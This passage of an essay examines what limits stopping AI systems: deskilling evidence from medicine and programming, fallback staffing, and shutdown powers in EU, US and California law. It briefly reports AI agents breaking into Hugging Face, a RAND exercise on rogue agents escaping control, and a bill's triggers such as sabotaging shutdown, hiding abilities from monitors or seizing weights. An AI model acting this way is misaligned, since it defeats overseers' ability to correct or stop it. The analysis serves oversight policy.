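5. The emergency manual still tells staff to return to manual scheduling. Nobody has tried to do so for three years.

Each step saves money, and at no point does anyone decide to give up the fallback.

Suppose the AI system goes offline during a storm and the airline needs 600 new schedules. A practised scheduler can produce 15 an hour, so the original 40 schedulers would have finished in one hour. Four would need ten hours, or 20 if lack of practice has halved their speed, and by then the next day's flights would be disrupted too.

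At step 2, the airline could still go back to manual work within days. After step 4, it would have to recruit and train people and buy software to do so, which could take a year. An auditor who read only the manual would not notice the difference.

### Convenience, habit, attachment and necessity

People say they depend on an AI system in several quite different situations:

| Kind of dependence | What happens when the system stops | What makes stopping easier |
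|---|---|---|
| Convenience | The work is slower or duller, but people can do it | A little notice |
| Habit | People have another way to do the work, but they forget about it or are clumsy at first | Using the alternative regularly |
| Attachment | People miss this particular system, even if another does the same job | Notice, and a replacement with the qualities they liked |
| Necessity | Nobody can do the work in the time available | Staff, tools or another system, ready beforehand |

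Shutting down a system is dangerous when people depend on it out of necessity, and attachment can make a shutdown unpopular enough that the company reverses it. One kind of dependence can also turn into another. The airline's system was a convenience at step 1 and a necessity by step 5, although the software may not have changed.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

The best-known case of attachment is GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI had rolled back in April 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

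In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o after all, on February 13. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, and that it had given newer models more personality and let users adjust their warmth. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

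A share of 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT on a given day. This share probably understates how many would have liked to keep the model, since free users could no longer choose it.

Other companies' software could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's application programming interface (API) after February 13, so the retirement did not test whether any business needed the model. OpenAI was also not removing a dangerous system in August, and it might have resisted the same protest if it had been. But attached customers did get OpenAI to reverse a decision within a day, and in an emergency a day can be too long.

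### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

Taking a tool away from people who use it for work is a better test of whether they need it. Italy's data protection authority did this in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT from April 1 until late April over privacy concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied over 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that the output of users in Italy fell by about 50% compared with users in Austria and France for two working days, then recovered.

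That figure is based only on whether a developer published a release (a finished version of a program). Only about 2.4% of developers did so on an average day, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The block had no clear effect on the same developers' total activity, or on developers who listed no employer or other organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before the block and four after it. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the block, and the quality of their work rose. A likely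 reason is that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing them down.

Some Italian developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine. But their colleagues' output suggests that the tool was mostly a convenience, and that what people say about their dependence doesn't reliably show how dependent they are.

A long shutdown today might not be as harmless. When the block began, ChatGPT was four months old, so nobody had had time to forget how to program. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, and many guides explained how to get around the block. If every such tool stopped for a year, programmers would have nothing to switch to, and some would never have worked without AI. But a year would give them time to learn.

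### Doctors who work without AI again

Medicine offers more direct evidence on whether skill fades. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of doctors' skill is their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

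Budzyń and colleagues published a study in 2025 of four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations that doctors performed without AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
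| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations with at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The 19 doctors were all experienced. A fall of 6 percentage points means that doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't choose at random which patients the doctors examined without AI, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The review found no other study that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill this way.

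A Norwegian trial has since reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
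|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the AI. If they are right, the first weeks of a shutdown would be the most dangerous, and doctors would then regain their skill through ordinary practice.

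The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In both studies, the doctors had learned to work without AI and then used it for only months. If AI is shut down ten years from now, hospitals may rely on doctors who trained with it from the start.

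### Programmers who learn with AI

A randomised trial that Anthropic published in 2026 studied people using AI while they learned something new. It had 52 software engineers, most of them junior, complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Participants who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill people need most when they check AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

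How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven others who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the people without AI. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so the better programmers may have asked better questions.

The quiz came minutes after a task that took about half an hour, so it provides little evidence of what people would remember a year later or how fast they would learn Trio if they lost the assistant. Still, the results show how a firm could end up with staff who have delivered working programs for years but can't repair them alone.

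A firm might not notice that its programmers depend on AI, because two programmers can hand in the same AI-assisted work despite having very different skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this point using records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice website, from 2018 to 2025. Some of them went on to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. An employer that wants to know whether its staff could cope if the AI were shut down probably needs a similar test.

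*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody knows how AI affects skills across a whole workforce. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Usage records cover millions of people, but they show what people do with AI, not what they have learned. The paper explicitly does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### The enrichment paradox

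Because there is so little long-term data, researchers have turned to models. Ecologists have found that giving prey more food can destabilise the balance between prey and predators, an effect they call the paradox of enrichment. Park, Kim and Han (2026) argue in *The enrichment paradox* that better AI could similarly destabilise human skill.

Their model follows two quantities. $H$ is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and $D$ is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes as follows:

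$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

The first part is learning, which happens only on tasks that people still do themselves, $1-D$, and slows as they approach full competence. Learning also depends on $H$, because people build on what they already know. The small number $\varepsilon$ stands for what a complete beginner can pick up from teaching. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

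If everyone behaves alike, delegation changes by

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma(K-H)+\delta D\right]$$

$K$ is the AI's ability, where 1 equals a human expert's. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a speed set by $\gamma$. They also delegate more when others around them do, and $\delta$ measures this effect.

Learning is slowest when people have almost no skill left. With Park and colleagues' values of 0.05 for $\alpha$ and 0.01 for $\varepsilon$, and with no AI at all, the equation gives these results:

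| Skill when the AI stops | Speed of learning at that moment | Time to reach half of full skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.0123 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.0098 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 0.0050 | 42 |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 92 |

By comparison, if $\beta$ is also 0.05, people who delegate everything fall from full skill to half in about 14 units of time.

Recovery is even harder if the AI remains available. When $K$ is 0.9, a fully skilled person is better than the AI and has little reason to use it. Once that person's skill drops to 0.2, the AI is far better, and would still be better if $K$ fell to 0.7. Making the AI slightly worse therefore doesn't get people to do the work themselves again, which is another case of hysteresis.

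Park and colleagues overstate their result when they call dependence practically irreversible even after the AI has gone. In their model, people do recover after a forced shutdown, though it takes a long time. In their supplement, they write that going from no skill to half takes about 2,000 units of time, but solving their equation gives 92, which is much closer to the 78 in their main text. People would need 2,000 units to reach full skill, not half, if learning never sped up from its very slow start. Their claim that a society could need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation seems to rest on the same starting speed.

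The critical ability $K^*$ is the value of $K$ at which average skill falls most steeply in simulations of 100 people who vary by chance. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as $K$ was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when $K$ was 0.85 and at 0.16 when $K$ was 0.90. This puts $K^*$ at about 0.85, though other settings move it between about 0.82 and 0.92. Without random variation, the equations have no such point below $K = 1$. Random variation pushes people into dependence earlier, so the threshold depends partly on how much randomness the model includes.

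Park and colleagues compare AI scores with expert scores on four professional tests and calculate that GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023. They treat this as an upper bound because tests may overstate how well a model does real work.

They write that existing data support the rates at which skill decays, but not the model's two stable states or its critical threshold, and that $K^*$ remains a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

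Even the decay rates are weakly supported, because each comes from a single observed decline. The rate for colonoscopy, a loss of 2% a week, is derived from the Polish result. At that rate, a doctor who relied on AI for a year would keep only 35% of the original skill, and the Norwegian trial shows no sign of a loss that large. The skill equation also closely fits mathematics scores from 15 countries over two decades, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, but schools changed in many other ways during that time. This test also didn't involve $K$, so it couldn't have revealed a threshold.

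### The objection from calculators

Most people today can't shoe a horse or work out a square root on paper, and they are no worse off. Someone could reasonably say the same about scheduling airline crews. If AI does the job better, people can spend their time learning something more useful.

Park and colleagues tested this argument by giving their simulated people a second skill. Moving the freed time into that skill raised total ability slightly, but only when the AI was bad at it, and people lost both skills when the AI was good at both. Calculators are safe in their model because they replace a very narrow range of tasks. Park and colleagues set that range at 0.01 for calculators and 0.80 for AI, but they chose these values and did not measure them.

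A simpler reply, which doesn't depend on the model, is that losing a skill is harmless as long as the technology that replaced it stays available and safe. Calculators meet both conditions. A broken one is easy to replace, and it is hard to think of a fault that would force a government to withdraw every calculator on the same day. But a hosted AI model can become unavailable to everyone in one evening, as Fable 5 did.

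The objection is strong when one developer withdraws one model, but it fails if the reason for stopping applies to all the models that could do the work. The airline would then need its schedulers, even if their skills had seemed outdated until then.

When AI replaces human skills, the only ones worth paying to preserve are those that people would need within hours or days of losing the AI and that would take much longer to relearn.

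### Keeping a fallback that works

Under an approach called safe fallback, AI developers would prepare a weaker, better understood model in advance and switch customers to it when they have to stop the stronger one. Regulators could require this, much as they require hospitals to have backup power. Anthropic's use of Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5 was a simple version of this approach. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes another arrangement that could help, in which organisations can turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt to new ones. It would not help in an emergency that came after that period ended.

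Loading another model onto a stopped model's servers takes time, so services that can't wait need servers that are already running a fallback model. If a developer keeps 50 such servers for its most urgent customers, at $20 an hour each, it pays about $8.8 million a year for machines that mostly sit idle. The weaker fallback model may also have the same fault as the stopped one, so developers have to test it before relying on it.

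If no AI model is safe to use, people have to do the work. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) says organisations must have a plan for an AI shutdown. The airline had one in its manual but had not recently tried to carry it out.

The airline would have found the problem if it had switched off the AI system on a quiet day and asked its staff to schedule by hand. Such a drill might reveal that a password has expired, or that the only person who understood the crew rules has retired. One drill day a month is probably enough.

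Keeping people skilled takes much more practice. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people must do a fixed share of their work without AI, with $K$ at 0.9:

| Work that people must do without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In the model, one day a week without AI preserves 92% more skill than no rule, but the resulting skill level of 0.305 is still less than a third of full competence. Keeping even half takes two days a week. The exact numbers are only as reliable as the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends a modest version of such a policy, in which pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low.

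Practising without AI can also harm the people the work is for. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about 76 more of every 1,000 patients when they had AI, so they would miss some of those polyps if they worked without it. The experienced doctors did about equally well either way, so a hospital could let them practise unaided with little harm to patients, but the less experienced doctors are the ones who most need to learn.

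The airline could also keep more staff. With 12 practised schedulers instead of four, it could produce 600 schedules in 3 hours and 20 minutes, or finish the 200 most urgent in just over an hour. At $80,000 each, the eight extra people would cost $640,000 a year. If a long outage would cost the airline $10 million without them and $2 million with them, they are worth the money when the chance of such an outage is above 8% a year. Without regular practice they would be slower, and an outage would have to be more likely to justify their cost.

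In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that spending of this kind can be a competitive advantage. In his view, a firm or country should count the benefit of AI only after subtracting losses from accidents and disruption, so later adopters that cope better with failures may overtake the early leaders. His scenarios are hypothetical, and the argument depends on failures being fairly common. If failures are rare, a rival that dismissed its schedulers could undercut the airline for years before the first long outage, and the airline might not be able to afford its extra staff that long.

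## Institutional limits: who may order a stop, and whether they will

An airline that has kept enough schedulers can get through a day without its AI system, but someone still has to order the system shut down. That person needs the legal power to give the order, the practical ability to have it carried out, and the willingness to give it. They may have any two of these without the third.

In November 2026, California's governor wanted the state to be able to shut down dangerous models. The companies he had in mind can switch off the models they host, but state officials had no legal power to make them. A government that bans an open-weight model has the power and the will to stop its use, but it can't reach all the copies. The British Post Office could have stopped using figures from a faulty accounting system to prosecute people, but for years it chose to continue.

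A new law would help in the first of these cases and do little in the other two.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their makers must design them so that a person can bring them to a safe halt with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A program that ranks job applications can stop immediately, but a surgical robot may first have to withdraw its instruments.

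Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign people with the training and authority to oversee it. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This gives a hospital or a bank a legal reason to stop the system, though it relies on the organisation to judge its own system.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

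The other power has been in force since August 2, 2026, when the European Commission became able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A recall of a hosted model could work much as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did, but a recall of an open-weight model would leave downloaded copies in use.

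### The export-control order of June 2026

The United States has no general law on shutting down AI models, but its government has already caused a shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the June order against Anthropic as an export control. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States, so an export order could apply to users there.

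Export controls are a poor tool for stopping a dangerous model because they restrict who may receive a technology. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5. Such a restriction makes sense when the worry is a foreign government, but little sense if the model is dangerous in anyone's hands or is doing harm without anyone's instructions. US law also largely exempts export decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a company that thinks an order is mistaken has few ways to challenge it.

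### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Lieu and Moran, would create a power to order a stop and give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but wouldn't need their consent.

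The Secretary can give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
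- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the ability to cause harm isn't enough to justify a shutdown order. If testers found that a well-behaved model could design a pathogen, the Secretary could not order it shut down until one of the four events had happened. Three of the four can happen before any deaths or damage, though.

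An order must be proportionate. It can block one account, cut off all users, stop the model from producing output or shut the system down. The company must then preserve the weights and the records of what the system did, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the department then checks. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the fault, but it also means the company could switch the model back on.

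The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and the bill's definition of an incident excludes "structured testing". The department could reasonably argue that a break-in at another company was no longer part of the test. The definition of a covered company is a bigger problem. The company must offer the technology to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes a model that only the developer's own staff use, and every new model until the January after its release. A court might instead count all of a company's large models together. The department could also change the definitions by rule, and would probably need to.

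An order under the bill also goes to the company that operates the model. This makes Feldgoise and colleagues' point about intervention owners a legal problem. The company may be unable to stop an agent that has moved to someone else's servers, and the bill gives the Secretary no power over the owner of those servers unless the owner is also a covered company.

The Secretary also has to find out about the incident. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their work in 13 hours.

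The American bill's penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that makes $500 million a year from its models. But a company that makes $1 billion a month takes in about $33 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still have revenue left over. The maximum fine equals daily revenue at $7.3 billion a year. The European fine is even weaker against a company that keeps defying an order. On $12 billion of turnover, 3% is $360 million, which the American penalty would exceed after 18 days. Both laws probably depend less on the fine than on a company's reluctance to defy a government openly, though the American bill also lets the Attorney General go to court.

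The U.S. House of Representatives recorded the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Feldgoise and colleagues also list S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Kean among the proposals for a kill switch. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that would provide an "emergency button"; this is probably S. 5417. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

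### California's order and what followed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, 2026. Its stated reasons include apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and agents that defeated their developers' security measures. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the order told two state agencies to study whether the law should require a kill switch, whether it would work, and how independent testers could keep checking it. Some headlines wrongly reported that California had already mandated one.

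Newsom became willing to consider this idea within two years of rejecting a similar one. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

The agencies' November 16 report recommends letting state officials order an immediate halt when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. Unlike the federal bill, this would allow a stop before any incident, but officials would be acting on a forecast and would sometimes be wrong.

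CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to act. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Reporting within two days would still be too slow to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might prevent the next one. The report also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

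The recommendations bind nobody. State legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and any that pass will go to a new governor, Xavier Becerra.

| Power | Who would use it | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop function in high-risk systems | The organisation using the system | Its own judgement, with a duty to suspend a system that poses a risk | EU law, but not yet applicable |
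| Restriction or recall of a general-purpose model | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | In force |
| Export control | US Commerce Department | A reason to keep the technology from foreign nationals | In force and used once, in June |
| Emergency order under H.R. 9917 | US Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | A bill |
| Emergency order in California | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or loss of control | A recommendation |

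### Objections to a government switch

President Donald Trump opposes any new guardrails. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports his view that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. He was responding to a call to slow AI development, not to the Lieu–Moran bill in particular.

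The June order gives his first point some support, since the government took a model away from the public without any new law. But it used a tool built for another purpose, which stopped far more than the order required. The argument about China is weaker against an emergency power than against a general slowdown, because a government that stops one faulty model for a week loses very little of its lead, unless it does this often.

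Another objection is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power, which The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls "the catch". An administration could use it against a company it dislikes, or threaten to. The bill offers some protection. The Secretary must find that an incident has occurred and report to Congress, and the company can go to a federal appeals court. The company can also petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order stays in force while the department considers the petition, which can take five days. If the department doesn't answer, the petition fails.

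Someone could also forge an order. A hacker who could shut down a model that runs hospital software would have a weapon, and the better the switch works, the more damage a false order does. The bill doesn't set out how a company should check that an order is genuine. One common protection is to require more than one official to approve it. Suppose there are three officials, each has a 90% chance of being reachable in time, and each has a 1% chance of approving a forged request, independently of the others:

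| Approvals needed | Chance that a genuine order goes through in time | Chance that a forged order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three people to approve a stop order looks like a good compromise. It cuts the risk of a forged order to about a hundredth and makes a genuine order only slightly less reliable. It protects much less against deliberate misuse, because three people who owe their jobs to the same president are not independent.

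IT Brew raises two practical difficulties. A shutdown can disrupt services that rely on the model, and when a model is built into business software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should stop it. The bill only partly addresses the disruption. When the department writes its rules, it must consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether to require measures including moving users to a backup or an earlier version, but it could then leave those measures out.

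The bills would require only that each large company be able to stop its own models. They would not require a universal switch, which Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, told IT Brew is "near impossible to implement today".

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Even officials with clear powers may not understand the situation they face. In Robot Insurgency, RAND's exercise about a global cyberattack by AI agents, Smith and colleagues had participants act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. The participants had to work out what the attack meant for the country, discuss how the government could respond, and recommend a course of action to the president.

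The participants' answers depended on who they thought was behind the attack. Those who suspected China wanted responses that were incompatible with those favored by participants who suspected terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. Washington needs Beijing's help to shut down servers in China if an AI system has escaped everyone's control, but asking for that help would reveal what the defenders know to the attacker if Beijing launched the attack.

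Suppose officials think the two explanations are equally likely, that the right response limits the damage to $20 billion, and that the wrong one lets it reach $100 billion. Acting at once costs $60 billion on average. Waiting a day to identify the attacker is better if the extra day adds less than $40 billion of damage. If officials are already 90% sure, acting at once costs $28 billion on average, and waiting is better only if it adds less than $8 billion.

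The participants therefore wanted ways to identify an attacker quickly, stronger critical infrastructure and a detailed plan written beforehand. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents really were rogue and had spread as far as the scenario described. Four rounds of role-play can't show what a real committee would do, and the players don't face real losses. But identifying an attacker has also been a problem in practice. Nobody knew until July 20 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, so before then even a government with a perfect kill-switch law would not have known which company to send the order to.

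### The Pentagon and Claude

Removing a model from one institution is a smaller job than shutting it down, since everyone else can keep it. The US military's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows that questions of legal authority can hold up even this. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose article is bylined to Anthropic's own model, Claude, reports that the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By early April, a federal judge had temporarily blocked the designation. The American Bazaar also reports the designation but attributes it to the White House.

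So the federal government was willing to order a stop, but a court took away its legal power to do so, at least for a time. California then gave its own agencies a way around the federal decision. According to The Machine Herald, an order that Newsom signed on March 30 allows the state's chief information security officer to let agencies work with a company the federal government has flagged, if the state concludes that the designation was improper. One government's order to stop using a system may therefore not bind another government's agencies.

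This dispute was over contract terms rather than a fault in the model, so it is weak evidence of how fast an agency would drop a system that had started to do harm. The practical work would be similar, though. Staff would have to list every program that uses the model, including those run by contractors, then replace and test each one. If an agency has 120 such programs and can replace 15 a month, the job takes eight months. If the order allows only three, 45 programs will be ready by the deadline, and for each of the other 75 the agency must either stop the work or grant an exemption. An exemption may be reasonable for a program that plans medical evacuations. But if the model is dangerous, the exempted programs are likely to be the ones where a failure does the most damage, because those are the hardest to do without.

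### Horizon

Horizon, which the British Post Office began to introduce in its branches in 1999, is ordinary accounting software, not AI. It is relevant here because the Post Office went on trusting it long after people had found its faults.

Many British post offices are run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for money missing from their branches. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made money appear to be missing when it wasn't. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison. The Post Office itself brought most of these cases.

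Fujitsu, the supplier, kept a log of known errors, and sub-postmasters complained about the faults for years. In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". In 2024 Parliament took the very unusual step of quashing convictions by statute.

Post Office branches depended on Horizon. The Post Office's attempt to build a replacement ran late and over budget, and branches were still using Horizon in 2025. But this dependence did not prevent the Post Office from ending the prosecutions, which caused the worst harm. It only had to stop treating Horizon's figures as proof, and branches could have kept using the system. Restricting Horizon's use in this way was one of the least disruptive measures available, and the technical and legal means to do it existed throughout.

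The Post Office had power over the software but was unwilling to admit its errors, and the way the institution worked helps to explain why. Admitting them would have called past prosecutions into question, so each conviction made the next admission harder. The sub-postmasters saw the errors but had no power over the software, and the contracts made the people who complained bear the losses. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and sub-postmasters had little access to such evidence.

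A benefits office or a bank could easily repeat this with an AI system that flags people for fraud. Horizon shows that a known fault can go uncorrected even when there is a legal power to act and an easy remedy. But it is a single case, remembered because it went so badly, and can't show how often institutions behave this way.

### The reversibility threshold

The Post Office could have recovered its judgement by listening to people who already knew what was wrong. An institution may also reach a point where nobody on its staff knows. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) calls this point the "reversibility threshold". Before it, an institution can rebuild its human expertise through normal processes such as yearly budgets, recruitment and training. Beyond it, rebuilding would take so much money for so long that the institution has no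 good reason to choose it over leaving the work to AI.

Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow dangers. Sahoo imagines governments around 2049, after AI has come to match people at most intellectual work, and describes how this habit could push an institution past the threshold. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work. The remaining staff can't keep up, so the institution hands more decisions to AI. Its people then get less practice making those decisions and become less able to question the AI's advice, which is a reason to delegate still more. They keep their votes and formal authority throughout.

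Sahoo puts the loss of expertise into an equation:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha U_t)$$

$C_t$ is the institution's ability to question and change what the AI recommends in year $t$. $D_t$ is the share of decisions that it leaves to AI, and $U_t$ is 1 if its remaining expertise goes unused that year and 0 if not. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 0.08 and $\alpha$ at 0.09. An institution that starts at 100% then has this much left:

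| What the institution does | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates everything and never uses its experts | 16% | 2% |
| Delegates everything but keeps its experts in practice | 43% | 19% |
| Delegates half and keeps its experts in practice | 66% | 44% |
| Delegates nothing | 100% | 100% |

In Sahoo's simulations, an institution reaches the threshold after about 18 years. Procedural fixes, such as formal channels for challenging the AI's decisions, delay this to about 25 years. Budgets reserved for long-term work, even during a crisis, delay it to about 38 years.

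However, the equation can't support the idea of a threshold. The term in brackets is never more than 1, so expertise can fall or stay level but never rise, however much the institution spends. This is as true for an institution at 90% as for one at 2%. Sahoo has to add the threshold separately, and we can't use the model to work out whether it exists or where it lies.

The two rates are doubtful as well. Sahoo derives yearly losses for whole institutions partly from studies of individuals over weeks or months. One work cited for the effect of disuse, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about how people remember words for a few seconds. Sahoo also claims support from historical data on institutions, but nobody has measured where the threshold lies for real institutions, and Sahoo leaves that as a question for research.

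The idea is still useful because a simpler calculation shows how something like it could arise. Suppose a regulator needs 40 experts who can examine an AI system without help from another AI. Each year 10% of its experts leave, and every five can train one new one, so the group can grow by 10% a year. With 20 experts left, the regulator is back to 40 in about seven years. With two left, it needs 31 years, and with none left, it can't train anyone.

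There is no sharp threshold until the last expert leaves, but a government that plans five or ten years ahead might pay for the first recovery and would hardly begin the second. It could recover faster by hiring from universities or AI companies, if they still have people who can do the work unaided. If every regulator and company has let the same skill lapse, there is nobody to hire. A regulator could start to assess its position by counting the staff who can still do the examination unaided and checking how long each took to train.

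## How separate limits combine into lock-in

A regulator that has lost its experts has trouble noticing that an AI system is faulty, working out the consequences of stopping it, and taking over the system's work once it is off. The loss tightens several limits at once, and limits that reinforce one another like this can lock a deployment in even if people could have overcome each one separately.

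### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described a problem with controlling any new technology. Early on, people can change the technology easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

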